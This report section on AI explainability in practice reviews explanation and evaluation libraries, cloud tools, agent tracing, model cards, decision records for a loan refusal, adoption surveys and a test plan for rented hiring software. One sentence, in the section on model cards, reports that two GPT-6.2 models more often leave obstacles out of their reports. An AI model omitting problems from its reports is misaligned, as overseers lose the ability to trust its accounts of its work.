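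With a closed model, the employer depends on what the provider chooses to measure and publish. It can ask how many bad outputs the provider's monitor catches, how many good ones it wrongly flags, how common bad outputs were in the test, and how well a text-only monitor did on the same cases. Inspecting an open-weight model won't answer these questions, because a different model can reach the same recommendation in a different way.

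## Choosing software, records and documents for transparency

An organisation can buy or download most of the software it needs to explain, test and record a model's decisions. Before choosing a product, the organisation should ask what access the product needs, what it produces, whether it checks its own output, what it costs, how much skill it takes to use and whether anyone still maintains it.

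### Libraries that produce explanations

| | SHAP | Captum | InterpretML | Alibi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Queries for any model, internals for the fast versions | A PyTorch neural network and its internals | Training data, to build an interpretable model | Queries for some methods, internals for others |
| Output | Shapley values and charts | Attributions for inputs, layers and neurons | An explainable boosting machine and its curves | Counterfactuals, rules, Shapley values and similar cases |
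| Check on its own output | Whether the values add up to the model's output | Calculation error, infidelity and sensitivity | Ordinary accuracy tests, because the curves are the model | Scores for how far to trust a prediction |
| Cost | Free | Free | Free | Paid licence for live use |
| Skill | Python, and choosing a reference | Python and PyTorch | Python or R | Python |
| Recent release | 0.52.0, May 2026 | 0.9.0, April 2026 | 0.7.7, March 2026 | 0.9.6, April 2024 |

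A lender with a tree model will usually want SHAP, the package that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list five working versions between June 2025 and May 2026, so the package is actively maintained. The notes also show why a lender should record which version it used. A March 2025 release corrected wrong Shapley values for missing data in some tree models, and the May 2026 release fixed a similar fault in the code that runs on graphics processors. A lender using an earlier version could have given the wrong reason to an applicant who had left a field blank.

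The May 2026 release also logs a message when the package shrinks a large reference dataset, which it used to do silently. But it logs the message at the "INFO" level, which Python hides by default, so an engineer still has to know to look for it.

Captum suits a team that has built its own neural network. For some methods it reports a "convergence delta", the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output they should explain. In the integrated gradients example in Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the gap is less than a millionth. This shows that the arithmetic is accurate, but the reference input could still be a poor choice. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, version 0.8.0 improved attribution for language-model prompts. piwheels' *captum* shows that the next version came out more than a year later. By then Captum's developers had retired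 its visual interface, Captum Insights, so an organisation whose reviewers relied on it would have had to replace it.

InterpretML is the best starting point for a lender that is still choosing a model. Its developers, Jenkins and Nori, say in *interpret* (2026) that explainable boosting machines are as accurate as random forests and boosted trees. Kruschel and colleagues' independent comparison on 20 datasets gives some support to that claim. The March 2026 release (InterpretML, 2026) made predictions for single cases faster, which helps a lender that decides applications one at a time.

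Alibi offers the widest choice of methods. One of them, the "anchor", finds conditions that keep the decision the same whatever the other inputs are. In the loan example, "missed payments and high debt" is an anchor, because the lender refuses such an applicant with or without a short credit history. Alibi's maker, Seldon, also provides a "trust score" for individual predictions, which could help warn a loan officer that a case is unusual.

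The licence is a larger obstacle. According to Seldon's *Licensing FAQs*, companies have had to pay to use new versions on live models since January 2024. Each version becomes open source four years after its release, and versions from before the change remain free. The changelog, Alibi (2024), records the switch in version 0.9.5, and version 0.9.6 was still the newest in November 2026. A lender would therefore pay for software that had gone two and a half years without a release.

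### Libraries that test explanations

| | Quantus | OpenXAI | xai_evals | EvalxNLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A model and its explanations | A model, or one of the supplied examples | A tabular or image model | A text classifier and its internals |
| Output | Scores on many metrics | Scores and comparisons of methods | Explanations and scores | Explanations, scores and a written summary |
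| Check on its own metrics | A companion tool, MetaQuantus | Synthetic data with known answers | Example comparisons | A case study |
| Cost | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Skill | Python, and choosing metrics | Python | Python | Python, and knowledge of language models |
| First published | 2022 | 2022 | 2025 | 2025 |

Much of the criticism of these libraries comes from people who have built competing ones. Seth, Rathore and colleagues (2025) object in *xai_evals* that OpenXAI relies on synthetic data and that Quantus can't check whether explanations match human intuition. They work for AryaXAI, a company that sells explanation software. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) say in *EvalxNLP* that neither library has metrics designed for text. These are useful warnings about coverage, but they don't show that the newer libraries give better results.

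The formulas in xai_evals show why a buyer should check what a score measures. With $x^{\setminus i}$ for the applicant's data with input *i* reset, its score for "faithfulness" is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|s(x)-s(x^{\setminus i})\bigr|\,|\phi_i|$$

In the loan example, the Shapley values score 4.92. The formula gives larger values higher scores whether or not they are right, so doubling all of them would double the score to 9.83, even though they would no longer add up to the model's output.

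A low "sufficiency" score is good, as in the usual version of this metric, but Seth and colleagues tell readers that a high score is good. Anyone who followed that advice in the loan example would name short history as the best single reason, although short history alone gives a risk score of 0. A third metric, "monotonicity", only checks whether neighbouring attributions have the same sign. It does not query the model, and any list of positive numbers gets the maximum score.

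The released code may differ from these published formulas. An engineer can check this in an hour by running the three-input loan model through the library and comparing the results with a hand calculation. The same check makes sense for Quantus, since some common metrics did badly in Hedström and colleagues' tests.

EvalxNLP compares eight explanation methods for models that classify text. In a test on film reviews, three methods came first across four measures of faithfulness. Dhaini and colleagues write that DeepLIFT, a method related to integrated gradients, did best on the two measures that partly hide words instead of deleting them, but in their results table plain gradients rank first on both, with 0.251 against 0.095 on one of them. Twenty people rated the software above 3 out of 5 on every question, but the researchers didn't ask them whether it helped them choose a better explanation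 method.

An evaluation library can reveal a trade-off that a demonstration would hide. Suppose an insurer uses a model to find damage in photographs of cars. In *ODExAI*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025) compared explanation methods for models that locate objects in images. With one model, a fast method took about half a second per picture and highlighted a point on the right object 96% of the time. A slower method took 71 seconds and highlighted the right object 88% of the time, but it scored much higher for faithfulness (0.863 against 0.549). A buyer who judged by eye would probably prefer the fast method, even though it described the model less accurately.

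### Explanation features on cloud platforms

Organisations that build models on a large cloud platform may already have explanation software. The table is based on the platforms' documentation as of 2025.

| | Amazon SageMaker Clarify | Google Vertex Explainable AI | Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Queries to a model on the platform | A supported model on the platform | A supported model and sample data |
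| Output | Shapley values and bias reports | Shapley values, integrated gradients and similar cases | Attributions, counterfactuals and groups with high error rates |
| Check | An alert if the ranking of inputs shifts over time | An estimate of calculation error | Error rates for the model, not the explanations |
| Cost | Computing time | Computing time | Computing time |
| Skill | Setting up a job and a reference | Setting up the model and a reference | Preparing a model in the right format |

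These services save a company from running its own servers, but the company still has to choose the reference, because a default one may not suit a refusal notice. The built-in checks also omit most of the acceptance test described earlier, including the shuffled outcomes and the check that changing the named inputs reverses the refusal.

Amazon's alert compares the ranking of inputs in recent cases with the ranking in the training data. The alert can mean that the model now relies on different inputs or that the kind of people who apply has changed, so an engineer has to work out which.

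Cloud companies rename and withdraw explanation features, so a lender should ask how much notice it would get and whether it could export its explanations. These features also won't explain a rented language model such as Gemini, because they only work on models the customer has built or uploaded.

### Tracing software for language models and agents

Tracing software records each step a language model or agent takes in a task. In the recruitment example, a trace would show the instructions, the files the agent opened, each call to the language model, the errors and the final shortlist, with the time of each. Tracing works with closed models because it records the traffic between the employer's software and the model, not the model's internal activity.

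The software can also test what it records. Arthur, a monitoring company, lets customers run an evaluation on many traces at once and automatically checks models with a compliance policy every 24 hours, according to its *April 2026 Release Notes* (2026). Such evaluations often use another language model as the judge. Young's two automatic judges disagreed widely about the same texts, so a person should check a sample of the verdicts.

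The trace may also be incomplete, because a developer can forget to connect one of the agent's tools. The employer can compare the number of model calls in the trace with the number on the provider's bill, and the messages in the trace with the email server's log. If the log shows that the agent sent 40 emails and the trace shows 36, the employer has found a gap without having to trust the agent or the tracing software.

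Storing the traces costs little. If the agent calls the model ten times for each application and sends 4,000 tokens each time, the text takes up about 160 kilobytes. A hundred thousand applications would need 16 gigabytes, or about $4 a year at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte each month. Vendors usually charge more because they bill for recorded events and evaluations. Privacy is the harder problem, since the traces contain applicants' CVs. Before recording starts, an employer should decide who can read the traces and when to delete them.

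### Documents written once for each system

A document about the whole system is much cheaper per decision. If it takes 80 hours to write, at an assumed $60 an hour, it costs about half a cent per decision over a million decisions.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the best-known format, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is a short document that states what a model is for, what data its developers used, how well it performs for different groups of people and where it should not be used. A system card covers a whole product, including its safeguards and safety tests. These documents can contain findings that a customer could not easily make. For example, the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol more often leave obstacles out of their reports came from OpenAI's system card.

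The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common form for describing the algorithms they use. They write a plain summary and then give details such as who owns the system, what part people play in the decisions, and what the risks are. The government publishes the completed records online. A person refused a public service can learn from a record that an algorithm was involved and whom to contact, but not why it gave that result.

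Singapore's AI Verify combines documents with tests. Its free software runs technical checks on a model, including Shapley values, fairness measures and tests of whether small changes to the input change the output. Staff also answer questions about how they govern the system, and they attach evidence. The organisation tests itself and receives a report with no pass mark. The first public version covered prediction models for tables and images. A separate tool for language models, Project Moonshot, came later.

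These documents are often incomplete. In 2024, Liang and colleagues published a study of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. A deployer would need the limitations and evaluation more than the training details. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the largest AI developers on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had also changed the questions and added companies.

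A legal or official duty doesn't guarantee complete records. The UK government made its standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in 2025 that the register held only 33 records as of January that year.

There is less evidence on whether anyone uses the documents. Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that the additions were moderately associated with more downloads. This suggests people notice model cards, but downloads don't show whether anyone understood a model's limitations or avoided misusing it.

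A more basic objection is that an organisation may treat the document as a substitute for understanding its model. A card for the loan model could correctly list its inputs, accuracy and owner without mentioning that a short history adds risk only when debt is high. A lender with that card would meet many disclosure checklists and still be unable to explain the refusal. The objection is right about individual decisions, but documents are still useful because they can record facts that Shapley values can't show, such as that a model was never tested on self-employed applicants.

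A lender can make its card more useful by writing claims that someone could check, such as "On 12,000 applications from 2025, the model wrongly refused 6% of applicants under 30 and 4% of older ones." An auditor could recalculate those figures, whereas "We tested the model for fairness" is too vague to check. The lender can then hand the card to a loan officer who hasn't seen it and ask which applicants the model shouldn't score, since making that clear is one of the card's main purposes.

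### Project Noor

A supervisor who receives only a bank's documents has to trust the bank's account of its model. BIS's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a plan to give supervisors their own tools for examining models that approve mortgages, set card limits or flag fraud. The prototype would combine explanation methods with tests of fairness and robustness. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium* (2025) presents it as something banks could use too.

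The prototype isn't public yet, so nobody outside the project can say how well it works. The Standard's *HKMA launches agentic finance panel and AI project Noor* reported in November 2026 that the partners (the Hong Kong authority, the BIS, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi Central Bank) planned to release it early in 2027. The BIS has said that Noor won't set binding standards and that banks remain responsible for explaining their models.

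The settings matter because Noor's charts could show differences between identical models unless a supervisor applies the same reference rule to every bank.

Hong Kong's regulator is also considering a registry of important AI agents. It will discuss the idea in a paper on how to supervise agents, which it announced in October 2026, according to The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking*.

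### Stages that lack tools

*The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review from Lund University, sorts 219 papers from 2020 to 2025 by the stage of MLOps they address and shows where there are gaps in the research. MLOps, or machine-learning operations, is the work of preparing data, building models and keeping them running.

| Stage | What the papers mostly offer | What is missing |
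|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Explanations of groupings, selected inputs and filled-in values | A trail from a change in the data to the decisions it affected |
| Training and checks before launch | Far fewer studies than for live systems | Repeatable tests of the explanations |
| Live operation | Monitoring, and explanations for people making decisions | Stored explanations, and ways to act on them |
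| After a decision | A few explanations for affected people | Ways to challenge or change the result |

Most studies treat an explanation as something to show once and discard. The review found that they rarely log explanations systematically, and almost none support the technical documentation required by the EU AI Act. Researchers also tested whether people could understand an explanation more often than whether it was faithful to the model.

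One system in the review uses machine learning to decide what to log, so that engineers store less. That may work for finding software faults, but nobody can easily see why it left something out. A lender needs to record the same fields for every refusal, including fields that looked unimportant at the time.

The review shows what researchers have studied, not which products are on sale. It excludes papers without peer review and covers only the first ten pages of results for each Google Scholar search. Most of the papers it includes also predate the AI Act. Still, a lender can't assume that a popular explanation library will store its results, because SHAP and Captum return numbers that users have to store themselves.

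### A decision record for the loan refusal

The lender can fill this gap by having its decision software write a record automatically. The entries below describe the refused applicant in the loan example. The dates and version numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and dates | Application 48213, complete 2 March 2026, refused 4 March, notice sent 5 March | To check the 30-day deadline |
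| Original data and sources | Debt at 46% of income, two missed payments, 14 months of credit history, from a credit bureau file of 4 March | To find an error at its source |
| Conversion rules | Version 7: debt is high above 40%, and a history is short below 24 months | To recalculate the model's inputs |
| Inputs | M = 1, D = 1, H = 1 | To see what the model received |
| Model | Version 3.2, with a stored copy and its hash | To run the same model again |
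| Result | Score 5.5, refusal above 3 | To compare with the new run |
| Human review | Failed at the scoring stage. Officer 112 saw the score and the reason, and upheld the refusal | To see who could have overruled it |
| Reference | Approved applicants with a score of 2: missed payments only, or missed payments and a short history | To repeat the same comparison |
| Explanation software | Version 1.4, a stored copy of all the software it needs, no random sampling | To repeat the calculation |
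| Explanation result | Resetting debt gives 2 and approval. Resetting either other input alone still gives a refusal | To check the stated reason |
| Notice | "Your level of debt. If it had been low and nothing else had changed, we would have approved this loan." | To see what the applicant read |
| Later events | None by 5 March 2026 | To find complaints, corrections and reversals |
| Access and deletion | Credit risk and audit staff, delete after 5 April 2028 unless there is a dispute | To protect the applicant's data |

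The hash is a short code calculated from the model file. It changes if the file changes, so a reviewer can tell whether the stored copy is the original. The deletion date is based on Regulation B, which requires US lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant. If the explanation software used random samples, the record would also need the seed and the sampled reference cases.

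A year later, a reviewer would recalculate the three inputs from the original data, run the stored model and repeat the search for reasons. The reviewer would then look for the cause at the first step that gives a different result. If the inputs differ, the conversion rules have probably changed, and if only the reason differs, the fault is in the explanation software or the reference.

The lender must add corrections to the record without overwriting the old data. Suppose the credit bureau later finds that the applicant's debt was really 35% of income. The corrected score is 2, so the lender should have approved the loan. A record with both figures would show that the model worked as designed and the notice described it truthfully, but that the bureau's original figure was wrong. If the lender had replaced 46% with 35%, the refusal would look inexplicable.

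A reviewer may not be able to repeat a decision made with a rented language model, because the provider can retire the model. The record should therefore hold the full instructions and documents sent to the model, its complete answer, the model's exact name, the settings and the trace. These show what happened, but not what the model would have done with a different input, so the employer has to run any tests that change the input while the model is still available.

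The lender should test its records before a court or regulator asks for one. Someone outside the team that built the system can choose 59 old refusals at random and try to rebuild each from its record alone. If they can rebuild all 59, the lender can be 95% confident that it could rebuild at least 95% of its refusals.

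## What ordinary organisations can use, and why research methods reach few of them

The lender in the loan example can query its model and has engineers to test the explanations. A firm with 40 staff that rents software to rank job applicants usually has neither that access nor the engineers. Surveys and interviews give a rough idea of how many organisations explain their models and what stops the rest.

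### How many organisations explain their models

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed more than thirty people from twenty organisations. Shapley values were the most common type of feature attribution, and engineers mostly used explanations to find faults in their own models. In the six examples the paper describes in detail, the explanations went to engineers in three cases and to loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators in the other three, but never to the people the decisions were about.

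Later interviews suggest that even specialists are dissatisfied with explanation methods. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language technology, ten in industry and five at universities. Eight had used SHAP and seven had used LIME, but only four thought their methods were good enough for their purposes. The sample is small, and the interviews ended in September 2024. But the interviewees had experience with explanation methods and had chosen to work on them, so organisations without such staff are unlikely to find the methods easier to use.

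Finance has the best survey evidence. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 50% of 340 financial firms said they used explanation methods, 27% said they didn't, and 23% were unsure or thought the question didn't apply. The 50% could include firms where one engineer had made a single SHAP chart. A contribution to the same report from CGAP, which works on financial inclusion, says only 23% of firms are "actively addressing" the lack of explainability. The report doesn't reconcile the two figures. They may come from different questions, since a firm can use an explanation method without doing much about the wider problem.

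There is less evidence about ordinary businesses. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on 3,503 telephone interviews from January to April 2026. It has sections on usage policies, human oversight and trust, but none on explaining decisions. According to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026), 32% of the businesses used AI, twice the share a year earlier, but only 14% of all businesses considered it highly or critically important to their operations. Many of the businesses that use AI may use it only for tasks such as drafting emails, where nobody needs a formal explanation.

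The research firm Corinium surveyed 1,004 executives and found that only 5.2% were fully confident that they could explain their AI's decisions to customers and regulators, according to the Spanish-language magazine IT Masters Mag. FICO, which sells software for making and managing such decisions, paid for the survey. "Fully confident" is also a demanding standard, and more than half of the executives fell between it and the 37.3% who were neutral or not confident.

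The size of the gap depends on what a survey asks. About half of financial firms say they use explanation methods, but far fewer executives are sure they can explain a decision. None of these surveys measured how often an affected person receives an explanation that somebody has checked against the model.

### Purchased models and scarce skills

Organisations understand the AI they buy much less well than the AI they build. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 77% of UK financial firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did for third-party systems. For those, most firms relied instead on the vendor's assurances and contractual protections.

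Purchased systems are also becoming more common. They made up a third of AI uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and 39% of AI systems in the 2026 edition. Among the systems that matter most to the firms, the share was 53%. The size of the change is uncertain because, as The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out, the questions and the mix of firms changed. Most of the detailed 2026 findings come from only 105 firms, and ten large respondents accounted for 62% of the most important systems. Small firms probably have less access than these firms because they have less power to negotiate contracts.

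Access would be of little use without someone who could run the tests. In the Cambridge survey, 131 AI vendors rated their financial clients' ability to use explanation tools. They rated 11% as having no expertise, 41% low, 41% moderate and 7% high. Vendors may underrate clients they hope to sell help to, but other surveys also find a lack of skills. According to ABC Money, the UK government survey found that limited skills or knowledge affected 67% of businesses that used AI and 78% of those planning to. Those figures cover AI skills of every kind, so they don't show how many businesses lack the skills to check an explanation.

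Small firms have the greatest difficulty. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) summarises an OECD study of richer economies, which found that limited finance, infrastructure and specialist skills held back smaller businesses. Firms also struggled with legal uncertainty and with fitting AI into their existing systems.

### Cost, the wrong reader and no agreed pass mark

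Interviewees told Dhaini and colleagues that explanation methods needed too much memory and computing power and were too slow for live use. Bhatt and colleagues had heard the same complaint about speed years earlier. A lender with a tree model has less excuse to avoid these methods because of cost than a firm that rents a large language model and pays for every query.

Staff time can cost more than computing. Some interviewees had trouble with unmaintained explanation libraries, which made extra work for the engineers who used them. In the Cambridge survey, 53% of firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI in total, which might not pay for even one engineer to work full-time on explanations.

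Even an explanation that is correct and easy to produce may not suit its reader. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees found that explanations they understood often meant little to clients and colleagues. The person producing an explanation may also be unable to interpret it, as with an engineer who could produce explanations of a model's decisions on medical texts but didn't know enough medicine to understand them. In October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that some firms had assumed their AI's output was clear without testing whether different groups of customers understood it, according to The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

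Organisations also don't know how good an explanation has to be. The interviewees wanted agreed metrics, benchmarks and clearer legal requirements. At workshops for Project Noor, the plan to give financial supervisors their own explanation tools, participants said some firms and regulators had become fairly experienced with these methods but that their practices weren't standardised. Without shared standards, customers and regulators can't easily tell a careful firm's explanations from a careless one's, so the careful firm has little reason to spend more on them.

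### Weak incentives

Managers may also prefer a model they can't explain if it performs better. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 bank executives in 31 countries, in which 63% said they would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance. The research firm FT Longitude ran the survey, and SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, sponsored it. The executives said only that they would consider the trade, and a bank might reasonably make it for a model that forecasts how much cash its branches need.

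The same survey's findings on what banks already do are more worrying. Of the executives, 92% said that at least one AI model at their bank ran outside its formal governance, and on average a fifth of models did. A bank that doesn't know which models it has approved can't reliably explain the models' decisions.

The Cambridge survey found a similar gap between concern and action among financial firms. Although 42% ranked algorithmic bias among their top five technical risks, 65% of the firms that answered a separate question didn't monitor their models for it. More regulators than firms put models nobody can explain in their top five (56% compared with 37%). One would expect this if bad explanations mostly harm applicants and customers rather than firms.

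This evidence doesn't prove which cause matters most, because no study removed one obstacle and checked whether firms then explained their AI systems more. Incentives seem the most basic cause, because if buyers refused products they couldn't test, vendors would have a reason to provide access and firms would have one to hire or train people to use it.

### What organisations do instead

Most organisations rely on people to check the output. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), the UK science department's survey from spring 2025, 84% of businesses that used AI said somebody gave at least some input or checked its results, and 67% said the checking was significant. The survey didn't measure whether the checkers catch mistakes, and experiments on over-reliance suggest that they often miss them.

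In the 2026 Bank of England survey, 94% of financial firms had firm-wide policies or standards for AI. Firms often reported approval by a person, review before launch and checks on the vendor, but much less often reported continuous monitoring or periodic review once a system was running. A provider can therefore replace the model inside a product after the firm has done its only serious review.

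Some organisations limit what an unexplained model can do. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 case study by Aleksandre Asatiani, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes how the Danish Business Authority did this. The agency gave its models clearly defined tasks, chose their training data carefully and controlled their inputs and outputs. These limits allowed it to use models that nobody could fully explain. The study covers one agency with its own data scientists, but a small firm can copy part of the idea by letting software sort applications without letting it reject anyone.

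Staff can also learn from what colleagues did with the same tool. For *Expanding Explainability*, also from 2021, Upol Ehsan and others interviewed 29 people about a fictional AI sales tool that recommended prices. Beside each price, it showed what the user's colleagues had done with earlier recommendations and why. Because the tool wasn't real, the interviews can't show that such notes improve decisions. But a note such as "The software ranked this applicant low because it missed her second page" takes almost no effort to keep and may help the next recruiter more than a Shapley chart.

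### Whether testing and appeals matter more than explanations

Some people think organisations should put less effort into explaining AI models and more into testing them. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, in medical AI, careful tests of accuracy should matter more than an account of a model's reasoning. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They could rely on evidence that it worked.

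The argument is strong for unfair patterns. Comparing many altered applications may reveal whether the software treats women worse than men, which reading a single rejection can't do. Haag's meta-analysis found that explanations have done little to improve people's decisions. An appeal can correct a mistake even if nobody finds out why the model made it.

A firm can't fully measure whether its hiring software picks the right people, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job. A trial of a drug such as aspirin avoids this problem by following both the patients who got the drug and those who didn't. Running the software on altered applications also avoids it, but this finds only the effects that somebody thought to test.

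Appeals have a weakness too, because people who don't know what went wrong have little reason to appeal. Suppose a firm's software leaves 480 applications a year unread, and 24 of those applicants deserved an interview. If 5% of the 480 appeal, and the 24 are no more likely to do so than the rest, the firm will hear from about one of the 24. If the rejection notice lists the main facts the software recorded, and half of the 24 notice an error, such as a licence missing from the record, and appeal, the firm will hear from 12. That figure is invented, and it assumes the software made factual mistakes that applicants could recognise.

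The opposing view seems right that a small firm should pay for testing and appeals before feature attributions. But the firm should still tell applicants what information the software used, because this makes an appeal more likely to reach the right people. The FCA's examples of good practice include firms testing outcomes for different groups, monitoring them, and making sure they can explain decisions, but the FCA doesn't say which matters most.

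### A plan for a 40-person firm

A hypothetical firm with 40 staff fills six vacancies a year and receives about 100 applications for each. It wants to rent software that ranks the applicants, so that a manager needs to read only the top 20 for each vacancy. That would leave 480 applications unread a year, as in the example above. The firm should send the provider a few questions before signing a contract.

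| Question | Answer that should worry the firm |
|---|---|
| What does the software use from each application, and can we see the facts it recorded? | "It considers the whole person" |
| Does it write its stated reasons separately, after it has ranked the applicants? | The provider doesn't know |
| How did you test it on jobs like ours, and what were the results by sex, age and ethnic group? | A certificate or an award, with no numbers |
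| May we upload altered applications and see the results? | The contract forbids it |
| How will you tell us before the model changes? | Updates are automatic and unannounced |
| Can we export the rankings and keep them? | Only while we subscribe |
| Can we switch off automatic rejection? | No |

Larger buyers negotiate over transparency in their contracts. The law firm Lewis Silkin says financial firms increasingly discuss terms such as audit rights, information about training data and model behaviour, and notice of updates. A 40-person firm probably can't get a standard contract rewritten, so it should compare several products and choose one that already offers what it needs.

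### A test with 60 applications

The firm can use a trial account to check whether the ranking responds to things that should matter and ignores things that shouldn't. The test takes seven uploads:

1. Choose 60 past applications for the same kind of job, all from people who hold a licence the job requires. Remove anything that identifies them.
2. Give 30 of the applications, chosen at random, typical men's names and the other 30 typical women's names. Upload them and record the top 12, which is the same proportion as 20 out of 100.
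3. Upload exactly the same files again to see how much the ranking varies by chance.
4. Swap the men's and women's names between the two halves and upload the files a third time.
5. Add a one-year gap in employment to half of the applications, upload them, then do the same with the other half.
6. Remove the required licence from half of the applications, upload them, then do the same with the other half.

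The firm alters only half the applications at a time because a ranking is relative. If all 60 had women's names, the order might stay the same even if the software gave every woman a lower score.

Suppose, when the names are swapped, nine people reach the top 12 only with a man's name and one only with a woman's name. If names had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The firm is testing two things that shouldn't matter, names and employment gaps, so it should treat anything below 2.5% as a warning, send the results to the provider and ask for a larger test.

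The licence test should give a much clearer result. Nearly all of the top 12 places should go to people whose applications still mention the licence. If they don't, the software is ignoring a job requirement, and a written explanation can't make up for that.

### Records and appeals

For each vacancy, the firm should save the job requirements it entered, the applications as uploaded, the ranked list, the date and the software version. It should also record who read which applications, where they disagreed with the ranking and why. This is a shorter version of the lender's decision record. A spreadsheet, a folder of files and a deletion date are enough.

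A manager should also read ten randomly chosen applications from outside the top 20 for each vacancy, or 60 a year, without seeing their ranks. If 24 of the 480 unread applications came from people who deserved an interview, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them, and would include three on average. Appeals without a useful notice would be expected to find only one.

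The firm should send a notice to applicants outside the top 20 before it holds interviews, while a successful appeal can still lead to one:

"Software ranked the applications for this job, and a person read the top 20. Yours was not among them. The software recorded that you have two years' warehouse experience and no forklift licence. If this is wrong, or you would like a person to read your application, you can reply within seven days."

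The firm hasn't tested whether the missing licence caused the low ranking, so the notice doesn't give it as the cause. Whoever handles the appeal should read the application before looking at its rank, and should have the authority to add the applicant to the interview list. If the product can't show which facts it recorded, the firm can still offer the review, but applicants will find it harder to spot a mistake. The law may require the firm to give a fuller explanation.

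### When to refuse the product

The firm should refuse the product if the provider forbids testing, won't announce changes to the model, or can't switch off automatic rejection. It should also refuse if the licence test fails, or if a warning about names or employment gaps remains after the provider has had a chance to investigate. Uploading identical files twice should give nearly the same top 12. If more than two names change, the ranking is too unstable to use for deciding which applications to read. The limit of two is a judgement, and a firm that reads more applications could accept a higher one.

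The firm should also refuse if the software would save it too little work. The estimates below assume that reading an application takes five minutes and that 5% of the 480 applicants appeal.

| Task | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|
| Questions to providers, and reading the contracts | 6 |
| First test, including preparing the files | 12 |
| Repeating the test after one model update | 4 |
| Setting up the records, notice and appeal procedure | 4 |
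| Keeping records for six vacancies | 3 |
| Reading 60 randomly chosen applications | 5 |
| Handling 24 appeals at 15 minutes each | 6 |
| **Total** | **40** |

Reading all 600 applications would take 50 hours, and reading only the top 20 for each vacancy takes 10, so the software saves 40 hours. Checking it properly also takes 40 hours, so in the first year the firm saves no time and still has to pay for the licence. In later years the checks might take about 20 hours, because the files and procedures already exist.

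The result depends mostly on the number of applicants for each vacancy. With 250, the software would save 115 hours in the first year and the checks would take about 51. With 30, it would save only five hours, and the manager should read every application instead. Vendors' estimates of time saved are unlikely to include the hours a customer spends on checks, so a firm should make this calculation before it asks for a demonstration.

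### What the plan leaves unknown

The firm still wouldn't know why the software ranks people as it does. It also wouldn't know whether the top 20 make better employees than the others would have, because six hires a year are far too few to show this. It would have tested only names, employment gaps and one licence, so the software might still mark people down for their address, their school or an unusual page layout.

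Finding no effect from names would not rule out harm. If swapping the names changed nobody's place in the top 12, the firm could be 95% confident that names affect fewer than about 5% of similar applicants. With 600 applicants a year, that could still mean up to about 30 people affected annually.

Small firms could reduce this uncertainty by sharing the work. Ten firms that rent the same product, with the same settings and for similar jobs, could each test 60 applications and combine the results through a trade association. If none of the 600 applicants changed places, the limit would fall from about 5% to 0.5%, and each firm would still spend no more than 12 hours.
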